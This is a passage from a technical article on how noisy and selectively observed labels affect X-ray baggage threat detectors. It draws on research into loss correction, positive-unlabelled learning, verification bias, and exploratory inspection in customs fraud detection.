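| Probable gun, simple bag | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Doubtful shape, simple bag | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Probable gun, complex bag | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

Clutter is visible in the image, so the model learns that gun shapes in cluttered bags usually have the label "harmless". It now ranks the probable gun in the cluttered bag below the doubtful shape in the simple one. No single threshold can correct this, because any threshold low enough to flag the probable gun will also flag the doubtful shape.

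Correcting this would require a separate error rate for each image. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, showed that when a and b both equal f for a given image, a threshold of t on the true probability becomes t + f(1 − 2t) on the probability of a noisy positive label. At t = 0.5 the threshold doesn't change, which helps in many uses of machine learning. But an agency may want to search any bag with at least a 10 per cent chance of containing a bomb. The correct threshold on the noisy probability is then 0.14 for images with a 5 per cent error rate and 0.34 for images with a 30 per cent error rate.

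The same paper proved that some image-dependent noise preserves the ranking, roughly when errors are most common on truly ambiguous images and become rarer as the evidence gets clearer. Some officer errors probably fit this pattern, but missing an unfamiliar combat knife does not, because a specialist could recognise the knife at once while most officers clear the bag.

### Wrong boxes and missing boxes

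The training labels for a detector that draws boxes can also include boxes with the wrong category, misplaced boxes, boxes around nothing and missing boxes. Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Noise Annotation*, added each error at random to a large set of everyday photographs. At a rate of 20 per cent, wrong categories lowered the detector's mAP by 2.4 points from 37.4, misplaced boxes by 2.0, missing boxes by 1.3 and boxes around nothing by 0.9. All four together lowered it by 10.8 points, compared with 6.6 for the sum of the separate losses.

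They also found that noisy labels lowered the detector's confidence scores in ways that mAP might not fully show. The noise formula predicts this, since label noise shrinks the scores but can leave their order unchanged. Because mAP depends on that order, a retrained detector could keep its mAP and still raise fewer alarms at the old threshold.

Missing boxes seem to be the most common of these errors in practice. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four well-known photograph datasets for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. In one of them, COCO, they found missing boxes equal to 44 per cent of the original number of boxes, partly because they also labelled objects that the original annotators had marked only as groups. Misplaced boxes came to 21 per cent and wrong categories to less than 1 per cent. When they counted only larger objects whose category most annotators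 agreed on, misplaced boxes outnumbered missing ones in three of the four datasets. So the missing boxes mostly belonged to small or doubtful objects, much as officers' misses do.

A missing box can train the detector to classify a threat as background. During training, the detector proposes many candidate regions, and the training program compares each one with the labelled boxes. A region that overlaps a labelled box enough, often by at least half, counts as an example of that object. The program usually treats all other regions as background, including one drawn perfectly around a gun that nobody marked.

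If a gun is unmarked, the usual loss function penalizes the detector more for giving it a higher score. A score of 0.95 gives a loss of −ln(1 − 0.95), or about 3.0, while a score of 0.05 gives a loss of only 0.05. Guns with boxes train the detector to do the opposite, so it gets conflicting signals from similar objects, as *Self-supervised Robust Object Detectors from Partially Labelled Datasets* (2020) points out. Some training software skips images that have no boxes at all. A missed gun in a cleared bag then does no harm, but the detector also learns nothing from the many cleared bags that really are harmless.

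The closest experiment to officers' systematic misses comes from medicine. In *Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage for Trauma Patients*, Sanner, Grauhan and colleagues (2024) trained a detector to find bleeding in head CT scans. They then deleted the labels of 20 per cent of bleeds under 1 cubic centimetre and 10 per cent of those under 10 cubic centimetres. On scans from an outside hospital, average recall, a measure of how many bleeds the detector found, fell from 0.653 to 0.571. On the same scans, shrinking, enlarging or shifting the labelled boxes reduced recall less, to between 0.602 and 0.643.

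On test scans from the original dataset, the deletions lowered recall from 0.877 to 0.831, a smaller drop than on the outside set, and average precision did not fall. An engineer who checked only average precision on these scans would have seen no problem. The outside set had only 18 patients, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The deletions were also random within each size range.

### Mix-Paste, an experiment on baggage images

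Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Augmentation Matters*, tested a remedy for noisy labels on X-ray images. Their main dataset, OPIXray, has 8,885 images containing five kinds of cutting tool, including scissors, folding knives and utility knives. They first checked 500 random samples by hand and estimated that about 5 per cent of the category labels were already wrong. To find bad boxes, they trained a detector and checked by hand the cases where its output clearly differed from the label. They found 291 bad boxes among 7,139, or about 4 per cent. This method would miss a bad box that the detector had learned to reproduce, so the true rate may be higher.

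The team then added noise to the annotations on the training images. At the 20 per cent level, each category label had a 20 per cent chance of changing to another category, and each box had a 20 per cent chance of being shifted and resized by up to 30 per cent in each dimension. They repeated this at 40 and 60 per cent.

The Mix-Paste method takes the patch of image inside a labelled box, blends it with a patch with the same label from another image, and pastes the blend back in the original place. If 40 per cent of labels are wrong, a single patch labelled "folding knife" has a 60 per cent chance of showing one. With two patches, the chance that at least one shows a folding knife is 1 − 0.4², or 84 per cent. The blend also looks a little like the overlapping objects in a real X-ray image.

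If one of the labels is wrong, blending can put two different tools in one box, and the detector may correctly recognise the tool that the label does not mention. A second part of the method, large-loss suppression, removes the penalty when the detector finds an object in the right place but gives it a different threat category from the label. It keeps the penalty for calling the object background.

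The table compares Mix-Paste with the standard detector it was built on. Under mAP@.5, a predicted box is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5. The stricter measure averages the results for overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Added noise | Standard, mAP@.5 | Mix-Paste, mAP@.5 | Standard, stricter mAP | Mix-Paste, stricter mAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 86.1 | 90.1 | 36.9 | 40.3 |
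| 20% | 81.1 | 87.0 | 31.5 | 38.3 |
| 40% | 70.0 | 86.7 | 25.7 | 37.0 |
| 60% | 56.7 | 81.8 | 18.4 | 33.7 |

Most of the gain came from blending. At 60 per cent noise, blending alone reached 80.3, and large-loss suppression added 1.5 points. The gain depended on matching the labels, since blending patches with different labels scored 55.7, slightly worse than the standard detector. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain seen without added noise to errors already in OPIXray, but more varied training images might explain it equally well.

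On PIDray, a larger dataset with 12 categories, the standard detector trained with 60 per cent noise scored 29.4 on the stricter mAP for the easy test images and 13.3 for the most difficult ones, the "hidden" set. Mix-Paste raised these scores to 51.3 and 21.9, though performance on the hidden set was still poor.

These results are the most relevant to screening, but the noise was random, unlike officers' errors, so the correct label remained the most common one. At 60 per cent noise, 40 per cent of folding knives were still labelled "folding knife", and the rest were spread over four other categories. Officers' errors, by contrast, would leave most guns in complex bags labelled "harmless". If officers consistently mistake one type of knife for a tool, a second patch of that type will probably have the same wrong label, so blending the two patches would not correct it.

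The experiment also included no missing boxes. Mix-Paste works on the contents of labelled boxes, so it can't recover a threat that nobody marked.

### Correcting the loss

If an agency knows its error rates, it can adjust the loss, the penalty that training reduces, so that the errors cancel out on average. For a given image, let T be the loss if the right answer is "threat" and H the loss if it is "harmless". Natarajan and colleagues published such a correction in 2013, and *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) derives a closely related one. With the error rates a and b defined earlier, the corrected losses are:

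- for an image labelled "threat", [(1 − b)T − aH] / (1 − a − b)
- for an image labelled "harmless", [(1 − a)H − bT] / (1 − a − b)

Suppose officers miss 20 per cent of threats and b is zero. Each image labelled "threat" then contributes 1.25T − 0.25H, and each image labelled "harmless" contributes H. Of 100 threats, the 80 that officers found contribute 100T − 20H and the 20 they missed contribute 20H. The total is 100T, the same as with correct labels.

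The correction assumes that every threat is equally likely to be missed. If officers miss 65 per cent of guns in complex bags but the engineers use the average miss rate of 20 per cent, 100 such guns contribute about 44T + 56H, so training would still push the detector towards classifying them as "harmless".

Engineers also need to estimate the error rates. They can measure a with planted threats, provided these are as hard to find as real ones. Menon and colleagues showed in 2015 that engineers can instead estimate both rates from the noisy data. If some images certainly show threats and others certainly don't, the highest learned probability is 1 − a and the lowest is b. This method works only if a and b are the same for every image.

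### Discarding labels that look wrong

Small-loss selection needs no error rates. Neural networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so a label that still produces a large loss early in training is suspect. In Co-Teaching, a well-known version, two networks train side by side, and each picks the small-loss examples that the other learns from.

Co-Teaching assumes that a wrong label conflicts with the model's predictions. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) tested the method on small photographs in ten categories. With nearly half of the labels wrong, Co-Teaching reached 65.8 per cent accuracy, against 63.3 for ordinary training, when the errors came from unreliable models labelling clear images. When the errors came from models labelling deliberately degraded images, it reached 44.9 per cent,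 against 60.6. Those wrong labels were plausible for the degraded images, and many of them fell into a single category. When only 10 to 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, Co-Teaching did slightly better than ordinary training with both kinds of error.

A missed threat in a cluttered bag also has a plausible wrong label, and officers' misses all get the same label, "harmless". Rare threats with correct labels may produce large losses because the detector has seen so few of them, and small-loss selection would discard them. Chen and colleagues also found that background regions dominate the loss in object detection, so selecting small losses mostly selects background. Adding three versions of the method to Mix-Paste cut its score from 80.3 to between 62.4 and 64.2.

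### Estimating each officer's error rates

When several officers have read the same images, their pattern of agreement shows who is reliable. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts with a provisional answer for each image, such as the majority vote, and uses those answers to estimate each officer's sensitivity and false alarm rate. It then recalculates the probability of a threat in each image, giving more weight to the more accurate officers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

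Suppose 1 per cent of the images in a review contain a threat, and each of three officers finds 80 per cent of threats and has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. If two officers report a threat and one clears the bag, the majority vote is "threat". But the method gives only a 35 per cent probability that the bag contains one, because threats are rare and two officers can raise a false alarm on the same bag.

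The calculation assumes that the officers err independently. With the rates above, a bag that all three clear has about a 1 in 10,600 chance of containing a threat. If the threats are ones that each officer misses 65 per cent of the time, the chance is about 1 in 310. The method would therefore be most overconfident about the bags where a wrong label does the most damage. It also needs several readings of each image, which checkpoints do not normally collect. Including planted threats would tie the estimates to known answers, and using separate error rates for easy and hard images would reduce the overconfidence.

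### Relabelling disputed images

Experts can correct categories and redraw boxes, but even intensive relabelling misses some objects. Penquitt and colleagues had annotators search each image in three rounds and collected at least 11 opinions on every object. Their experts spot-checked the labels and estimated that 13.1 per cent of objects in COCO were unlabelled before the work and 6.1 per cent after it. Relabelling was more complete in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), which dealt only with pedestrians. Experts checked 200 of the relabelled images and found only two people who were arguably missing.

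Annotators in the 2026 project also tended to agree with whatever category they were shown. Showing the proposed category for kitchen objects raised its share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points, although the bias did not appear in a dataset of street scenes. An expert reviewing a disputed bag should therefore give an opinion before seeing the officer's decision or the detector's mark.

Experts can't review every image, so engineers have to choose which ones to send them. Penquitt and colleagues compared several tools for finding label errors, including ones that had done well on artificial noise. The simplest method, which was to review the detector's marks that match no label, starting with the most confident, worked best. On COCO, at the best cut-off, 38 per cent of the marks it selected were real label errors, and it found 51 per cent of all the errors. The same approach would work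 for cleared bags, but only for threats that the detector can already recognise.

### Treating cleared bags as unlabelled

The last option is to stop calling cleared bags harmless. Positive-unlabelled learning uses a set of known threats and a pool of images that might contain anything. If π is the share of threats in the pool, the pool's average "harmless" loss is a mixture, with a fraction π coming from threats and the rest from harmless bags. Engineers can estimate the threats' part from the known threats and subtract it:

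total loss = π × (average T for known threats) + (average H for the pool) − π × (average H for known threats)

Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, applied positive-unlabeled learning to the regions inside an image, so that an unmarked region was not automatically treated as background. They also kept the estimated loss for harmless regions from falling below zero. The estimate involves a subtraction, and a flexible model can overfit by driving the result negative.

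They tested the method on two photograph datasets by deleting boxes at random, and it beat ordinary training over a wide range of deletion rates. Results were better still when the same total number of labelled objects came from fewer images with every object marked, rather than more images with gaps. This suggests that a screening agency should fully unpack a modest number of bags and mark everything relevant in them before collecting a much larger number of partial records.

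Yang and colleagues corrected only the detector's first stage, which proposes regions. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) found that missing labels hardly affected that stage and did most of their damage in the second, which names the objects. *SparseDet* (2022) removes the background label from any unmarked region that strongly resembles an object. With either method, an agency risks more false alarms, because the detector may also go uncorrected when it mistakes a hair dryer for a gun.

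The method needs a value for π. Yang and colleagues estimated it during training from the number of regions that the detector scored as likely objects. They noted that earlier work had found that the method tolerates errors in π of only about 20 per cent. In the million-bag example, π for the cleared bags is 40 in 950,000, and no agency could know this without opening some of those bags.

The correction also assumes that the known threats are typical of all threats. Random deletion guarantees this in an experiment, but officers find easy threats more often than hard ones. If officers never recognise a certain knife, it will not appear among the known threats. The subtraction then does not correct for that knife, and every image of it in the pool still trains the detector to classify it as harmless.

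## Bags that are never searched

To find out how many threats are in cleared bags, an agency has to open some that nobody suspected. Otherwise, it has ground truth only for the bags that someone chose to search, a problem researchers call *selective labels*.

Selective labels are common outside security. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that a lender must make a loan to learn whether the borrower repays. Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions in 2017, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the same example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back for trial.

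*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as Y = ZY*. For baggage, Y* is 1 if the bag contains a threat, and Z is 1 if someone searches it. An unsearched bag with a gun inside has Z = 0, so its recorded label is 0, or "harmless".

*Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams*, by Soemers, Brys and colleagues, assumes that experts can check only a small number of transactions a day but that the rest will get labels later. For example, the bank can treat a payment as genuine if the cardholder has not complained after seven days. An unsearched bag gets no such later label, because a passenger who carries a knife through a checkpoint does not report it.

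### Sensitivity on searched bags

Suppose officers search every bag that triggers an alarm and no others. The detector raises alarms on 50,000 of a million bags, and the searches find 160 threats.

| | Alarm, searched | No alarm, not searched |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Threat** | 160 | |
| **No threat** | 49,840 | |
| **Total** | 50,000 | 950,000 |

The detector's sensitivity on the searched bags is 160 out of 160, or 100 per cent. It would still be 100 per cent if the detector had missed 4,000 threats, because the calculation excludes missed threats. If the unsearched bags contain 40 threats, as in the earlier million-bag example, the true sensitivity is 160 out of 200, or 80 per cent.

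The false alarm rate on the searched bags is also 100 per cent, since every harmless bag among them had triggered an alarm. This error is easy to correct because nearly all of the million bags are harmless. The true rate is very close to 49,840 in a million, or about 5 per cent, whether the detector missed 40 threats or 400.

Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA blood test is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have prostate cancer, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review of 112 studies in major medical journals found verification bias in 54 per cent of them.

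The bias also distorts comparisons between versions of a retrained detector. Suppose a new version catches 30 of the 40 threats that the old one missed, but misses two that the old one caught. The old search records contain none of those 40 bags, so a comparison based on them would count the two new misses but not the 30 new catches. The new version would look worse even though it catches 28 more threats overall.

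### Two corrections

Begg and Greenes devised the standard correction for verification bias. It requires searches of some bags with alarms and some without. The method takes the share of searched bags that contained a threat in each group and applies it to the whole group:

sensitivity = N₁r₁ / (N₁r₁ + N₀r₀)

Here N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of bags with and without an alarm, and r₁ and r₀ are the shares of searched bags in each group that contained a threat. Suppose a checkpoint searches a random half of the bags with alarms and a random tenth of the others.

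| | Bags | Searched | Threats found | Estimated threats in the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Alarm** | 50,000 | 25,000 | 80 | 160 |
| **No alarm** | 950,000 | 95,000 | 4 | 40 |

The detector had flagged 80 of the 84 threats found, an apparent sensitivity of 95 per cent. The corrected sensitivity is 80 per cent, or 160 out of 200.

*Inverse-probability weighting* gets the same answer by making each searched bag stand in for similar bags that nobody searched. Let e be a bag's chance of a search, A be 1 if it triggered an alarm, and Y be 1 if it contained a threat. Summing over the searched bags,

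sensitivity = Σ(AY/e) / Σ(Y/e)

A threat found in the alarm group had a one-in-two chance of being searched, so it counts as two threats, while one found in the other group had a one-in-ten chance and counts as ten. Weighting is more flexible than a correction with two groups because the chance can also vary with the lane, the time of day or the detector's score. Engineers can use the same weights in training by multiplying the loss for each searched bag by 1/e, where e is the bag's chance of being searched.

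Both methods need every kind of bag to have a known, nonzero chance of being searched. If officers never search bags that raise no alarm, r₀ is zero divided by zero, and no weight can make up for a group with no searched bags. Very small chances also cause trouble, because if the checkpoint searches one in 1,000 of those bags, a single find counts as 1,000 threats.

The estimate in the example is uncertain even with generous sampling, because it depends on only four finds. The number of finds would fall between one and eight about 96 per cent of the time by chance. One find would give a corrected sensitivity of 94 per cent, and eight would give 67 per cent. The simulation study that used the PSA example also found the corrections inadequate for medical tests with few false negatives, and a good threat detector at an airport has very few.

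### When officers choose what to search

The corrections also assume that the searched bags are typical of their group. This assumption fails when officers choose a bag for a reason the log does not record, such as an odd shape or a nervous passenger. Suppose suspicion leads officers to open 1,000 bags that raised no alarm, and they find four threats. Applying that rate to all 950,000 bags without alarms gives 3,800 missed threats instead of 40, and the detector's estimated sensitivity falls from 80 per cent to 4 per cent.

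If the person choosing which bags to search has information that the model lacks, the data can usually give only a range of possible answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows this for some measures of performance. For the table with two empty cells, the range is too wide to be useful. The unsearched bags could contain anything from no threats to 950,000, so the sensitivity could be anything from almost zero to 100 per cent.

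*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for missing outcomes often fail even when the log contains everything the expert saw. It proposes using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill in some of those outcomes. At a checkpoint, that would mean labelling a bag harmless if practically every officer would clear it. This is reasonable for a bag of clothes, but if officers share a blind spot, the threats it causes them to miss would also be labelled harmless.

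*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses the differences between people who handle similar cases. Suppose bags reach two officers more or less at random. Out of every 100,000 bags, the lenient officer searches 4,000 and finds 16 threats, while the strict one searches 8,000 and finds 18. If the strict officer searches every bag the lenient one would, the 4,000 extra searches found two extra threats. This is evidence about borderline bags, although the strict officer might simply be better at spotting threats. The comparison provides no evidence about bags that neither officer would search.

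### How many random searches it takes

Having a computer pick bags at random removes the influence of officers' choices, but finding even a few threats this way would take a very large number of searches. With 40 threats among 950,000 unsearched bags, searching one bag in 1,000, or 950 bags, would find 0.04 threats on average, with a 96 per cent chance of finding none.

Finding no threats in a random sample is also weak evidence that few were missed. If officers search 950 bags at random and find nothing, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit is still about three threats per 950 bags, or 3,000 in the whole group. If 3,000 threats were missed and 160 were found after alarms, sensitivity would be only 5 per cent.

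A checkpoint would need almost 69,000 random searches for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 40 threats. Finding ten would take about 237,500 searches on average, a quarter of all the unsearched bags. At five minutes a bag, that is nearly 20,000 hours for ten training examples. These figures assume that searches never miss a threat.

Searching more of the bags that score just below the alarm threshold would help find missed threats. If the top tenth of unsearched bags by score contained 30 of the 40 threats, finding ten of them would take about 31,700 searches. The other 855,000 bags would contain the remaining ten threats, or one in 85,500 bags, and these would be the threats that look least like anything in the training data.

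### Random inspections at the US border

Random inspection works well when the target is common. APHIS, the US agency that protects farming from foreign pests and diseases, runs a monitoring programme that samples arriving air passengers. According to APHIS's *AQIM Program Fiscal Year Summary Report* for 2025, the goal was about 300 samples a month at most airports, with a complete hand search of every carry-on and checked bag. The national rate of prohibited farm items was 9 per cent, so 300 samples would give about 27 finds. In the million-bag example, 300 random searches would give about 0.01 threat finds.

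In fiscal year 2000, the programme's random samples suggested that 5.9 per cent of air passengers' baggage contained prohibited farm items, while routine inspections found them at a rate of only 1.5 per cent, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Safeguards to Prevent Entry of Prohibited Pests and Diseases* (2003). For vehicles, the figures were 2.8 and 0.2 per cent. But the auditors found that 60 per cent of the ports they visited had not followed the sampling plans, so the size of these gaps is doubtful.

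In COMPEX, CBP's equivalent for passenger vehicles, a computer randomly selects vehicles that officers have cleared, and further checks look for violations the officers missed. According to GAO's *Land Ports of Entry*, CBP estimated the total number of major violations by multiplying the violation rate in these random audits by the number of travellers whom officers had not referred for further inspection, then adding the violations that officers had found in the normal way. This is essentially the Begg and Greenes correction, with the officer's decision in place of the alarm.

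CBP considered extending COMPEX to cargo but decided against it. Officials told GAO that violations were rarer in commercial vehicles, so a reliable estimate would need many more examinations, and that each examination took longer. The traveller sample was large enough to estimate overall compliance with the law, which was above 99 per cent, but too small to estimate unlawful entries at border crossings, according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Officials also told GAO that the programme would not operate in fiscal year 2026 and that they did not know when it would resume.

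Random selection is hard to maintain. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) found that inspectors did not always follow the rules for choosing the sample or search as thoroughly as required. An officer who skips an awkward vehicle or gives a friendly family a quick look makes a random sample selective. APHIS's inspection form, *Air Passenger Baggage AQIM* (2026), requires a complete record even when inspectors find nothing. Airports that already have to hand-search a fixed percentage of bags could get useful data from those searches if a computer chose the bags, officers unpacked them fully, and the log kept them separate from searches on suspicion.

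### When to plant threats instead

The number of random searches needed to find ten examples of an item is ten divided by the item's prevalence. That is about 110 searches for an item in 9 per cent of bags and 1,000 for an item in one bag in 100. An agency can therefore use random searches to train a detector on common contraband, such as food or undeclared goods. Guns and bombs are much rarer, so the searches would mostly turn up harmless bags.

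Planted threats are far more efficient for rare items. If an agency sends 300 known threats through a checkpoint and the officers and detector together find 80 per cent of them, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The agency also gets 300 correctly labelled training images.

Planted threats can also help estimate how many real threats are among the cleared bags, a figure that positive-unlabelled learning requires. If a checkpoint finds 80 per cent of planted threats and 160 real ones, it probably received about 200 real threats and missed 40. But if real threats are harder to find and the checkpoint catches only 60 per cent of them, it received about 267 and missed 107. Planted threats can't reveal a type of weapon or concealment that the agency has not thought of, and at these rates a random search would find one only by luck.

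### Searching to find and searching to learn

An agency that can search only a fixed number of bags has to divide its searches between *exploitation*, which targets the bags most likely to contain a threat according to the current model, and *exploration*, which gathers labels to improve the next model. Without exploration, the feedback loop can preserve the model's mistakes. If the detector gives a new kind of concealment a low score, nobody opens the bag, no label corrects the score, and the next version gives that concealment a low score too.

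Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated this problem for insurance claims. When investigators always took the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud, the model could fail to learn the true pattern however many claims it processed. When they instead drew claims by lottery, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud, the model appeared to learn the pattern correctly. Such a lottery still favours suspicious cases, and because each case's chance of selection is known, an auditor can use those chances for inverse-probability weighting.

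*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) describes a lottery that gives the best chance of selection to the cases the model would otherwise be least likely to choose. This suits an agency that does not know where its blind spots are. At a checkpoint, however, officers would spend most of their exploratory searches on the bags that look safest to the model, inconveniencing their owners.

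Exploration does not always improve a model. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), earlier research on card fraud found that models learned most when the highest-risk transactions were investigated. Fraud was very rare in that setting, so most other choices would probably have been genuine payments. Soemers and colleagues got a different result with a method that mixed exploration and exploitation. They tested it on 48 hours of real transactions, in which 492 out of 284,807 were fraudulent. Towards the end of the period, it caught more fraud by value than two conventional models.

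### Replaying customs inspections

The closest real data on exploration in a retraining loop come from customs declarations, not X-ray images. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used several years of import records from three African countries, labelled M, N and T. Customs officers there had inspected nearly all imports, so the researchers knew whether almost every item was fraudulent. They could simulate those years, show the model inspection results only for the goods it selected, and still count the fraud it missed.

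Each record included the declared price, weight, importer, type of goods and country of origin. The model started with one month of results. Every week it selected goods to inspect and was retrained on the results. The simulation began by inspecting everything and cut the rate by 10 percentage points a week until it reached 10 per cent, where it stayed. Most customs offices inspect less, perhaps 1 to 5 per cent.

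Kim and colleagues compared three ways to choose which goods to inspect. The first took only the most suspicious goods. The other two reserved a tenth of the inspections for exploration. One chose those goods at random, and the other used an "uncertain" rule, which favoured goods that the model was unsure about, that differed from one another, and that might yield a lot of tax. They scored each method by the extra tax it recovered, as a share of the most that any choice of goods could have recovered.

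| Country | Share of imports with fraud | Most suspicious only | With 10% random | With 10% uncertain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| M | 1.6% | 0.596 | 0.615 | 0.613 |
| N | 4.1% | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.846 |
| T | 8.2% | 0.156 | 0.567 | 0.576 |

Exploration more than tripled the tax recovered in T, with the same total number of inspections, but made little difference in M and N. Choosing uncertain goods was hardly better than choosing at random. Kim and colleagues recommended that customs offices start with a simple method.

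In the simulation on T's records, the model without exploration selected about 411,000 items over five years, from only 1,392 importers. The version with exploration used about 41,000 inspections on items from 8,744 importers, and its search for suspicious goods then covered 7,944 importers. One importer had brought in 59 items since 2015, eight of them fraudulent, and none had been inspected in the simulation. An exploratory check in August 2017 found a fraud, and the updated model then caught later ones, while the version without exploration never caught this importer.

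Trade in T also changed a lot during the period. For one group of goods, a third country replaced the two main suppliers from 2017. When changes like this make the patterns a model learned stop holding, it is called *concept drift*. Kim and colleagues had also tested an earlier version of their model in a live customs pilot and found that drift "could be fatal" to its performance. They gave no figures for the pilot, so all the measured evidence comes from the simulations.

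### Adjusting the amount of exploration

A customs office can't know in advance what share of its inspections to use for exploration. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, therefore developed ADAPT, a method that adjusts the share every week. They tested it on the same three countries and a fourth, C. The inspection rate was 10 per cent everywhere except M, where fraud was rare and easy to predict and the rate was 2 per cent.

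ADAPT first calculates a drift score from 0 to 1, which measures how much the new week's declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks. It then limits the exploration share, the proportion of inspections devoted to random checks, to within 0.25 of that score. A drift score of 0.3, for example, allows a share between 5 and 55 per cent. ADAPT picks a share at random from that range, with better odds for shares that led to a lot of fraud being found in earlier weeks. Because ADAPT tries only one share each week, it divides the result by the probability of having picked that share, another use of inverse-probability weighting.

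The table gives results for the last six months of each simulation. A score of 1 would mean the inspected goods included as much fraud as possible.

| Country | Best fixed share of random checks | No random checks | Best fixed share | ADAPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C | 20% | 0.264 | 0.299 | 0.298 |
| T | 10% | 0.096 | 0.447 | 0.391 |
| M | 0% | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.870 |
| N | 0% | 0.874 | 0.874 | 0.857 |

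In T, the model without random checks ended up performing slightly worse than choosing every inspection at random, which scored 0.100. ADAPT avoided that collapse without needing to know the right share of random checks in advance, but it reduced performance somewhat in the two stable countries. In M and N, no exploration was best, whereas Kim and colleagues found that exploration helped slightly there, using a different model and, in M, a higher inspection rate.

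The benefit of exploration was clearest for new importers. Among goods from new importers in T, ADAPT recovered 13.2 per cent of the available tax, compared with 1.1 per cent for the model without exploration. In C, after trade patterns began to change in 2018, the figures were 39.5 and 34.6 per cent.

*GraphFC* (2023), a later customs study, links related transactions in a network and trains on both inspected and uninspected declarations. This makes better use of a small number of labels, but it does not select which uninspected goods an officer should open.

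### From customs forms to X-ray images

The failure in country T could happen to any detector that learns only from the searches it prompts. The remedy, exploratory inspection, is harder to apply to bags because fraud in these countries was roughly 80 to 400 times as common as threats in the million-bag example. The 41,000 exploratory inspections in T found about 2,400 frauds. The same number of random searches among the 950,000 unsearched bags would find about 1.7 threats.

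Customs officers also gain more from each discovery. An importer who undervalues one shipment may do it again under the same name, so a single find can lead to many others. A baggage detector has only the image, so finding one ceramic knife helps only if later knives look similar. A customs office can also lose some tax this month to recover more next year, but an airport can't let a suspected bomb through to free up time for exploratory searches, so it would have to do them on top of its usual ones.

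The customs results are therefore most relevant to contraband that is fairly common, and possibly to passenger vehicles. CBP now scans many vehicles before the officer's interview, according to GAO, so it collects images of many that are never searched. If COMPEX resumed and CBP linked its audits to those images, CBP would have ground truth for a random sample of cleared vehicles. It could use that sample to estimate how often common kinds of contraband get past both the scan and the officer.

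## When the detector influences the officers who teach it

In the customs simulations, inspection results went straight back to the model. At an X-ray screen, the officer usually sees the detector's marks before deciding, so the detector can also influence the decision that becomes its next training label.

Suppose a detector recognises pistols well and ceramic knives badly. It draws a box around a pistol, the officer looks there first, a search confirms the gun, and the image enters the database correctly labelled. A later bag contains a ceramic knife but raises no alarm. The officer takes this as a sign that the bag is safe, looks at it more briefly and clears it, so the knife enters the database as "harmless". The next version trains on both images and gets better at pistols and worse at ceramic knives. Officers then see even fewer boxes around ceramic knives.

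Psychologists distinguish *compliance*, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, from *reliance*, which is treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is there. Too much reliance leads officers to miss threats that the detector missed. They can also comply too little and dismiss real alarms, typically after many false ones. This is called the cry-wolf effect.

Both errors label a threat "harmless", but a dismissed alarm does more damage per image because the detector had given that threat a high score, so the wrong label produces a larger loss.

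When an officer believes a false alarm, the mistake tends to correct itself, because someone opens the bag and finds nothing. The feedback loop therefore removes false alarms more reliably than it removes misses, as long as the label comes from the search result and not from the officer's decision.

### Real alarms that officers dismiss

How much alarms help depends on an officer's experience. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) describes two experiments with officers from two international airports. The experiments compared screening without a detector, screening with marks that the officer could dismiss, and automatically sending every bag with an alarm to be searched. Officers with less than a year's experience found substantially more bombs with the detector, and more *bare explosives*, which lack the battery,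 trigger and wires that make a bomb recognisable. Experienced officers were already good at finding bombs, and the detector improved only their detection of bare explosives.

The automated decision gave the best detection, with slightly more false alarms. Marks that officers can dismiss are less clearly useful. *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage* (Sterchi, 2019), a doctoral thesis covering the same research, reports that detection of bare explosives improved only when officers could not overrule the alarm.

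In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport officers on simulated bags, using three explosives detectors. The figures in the table come from *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss research centre that took part in the work.

| Detector | Explosive threats flagged | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that were real | Share of alarms officers followed |
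|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Set for fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Typical detector, switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

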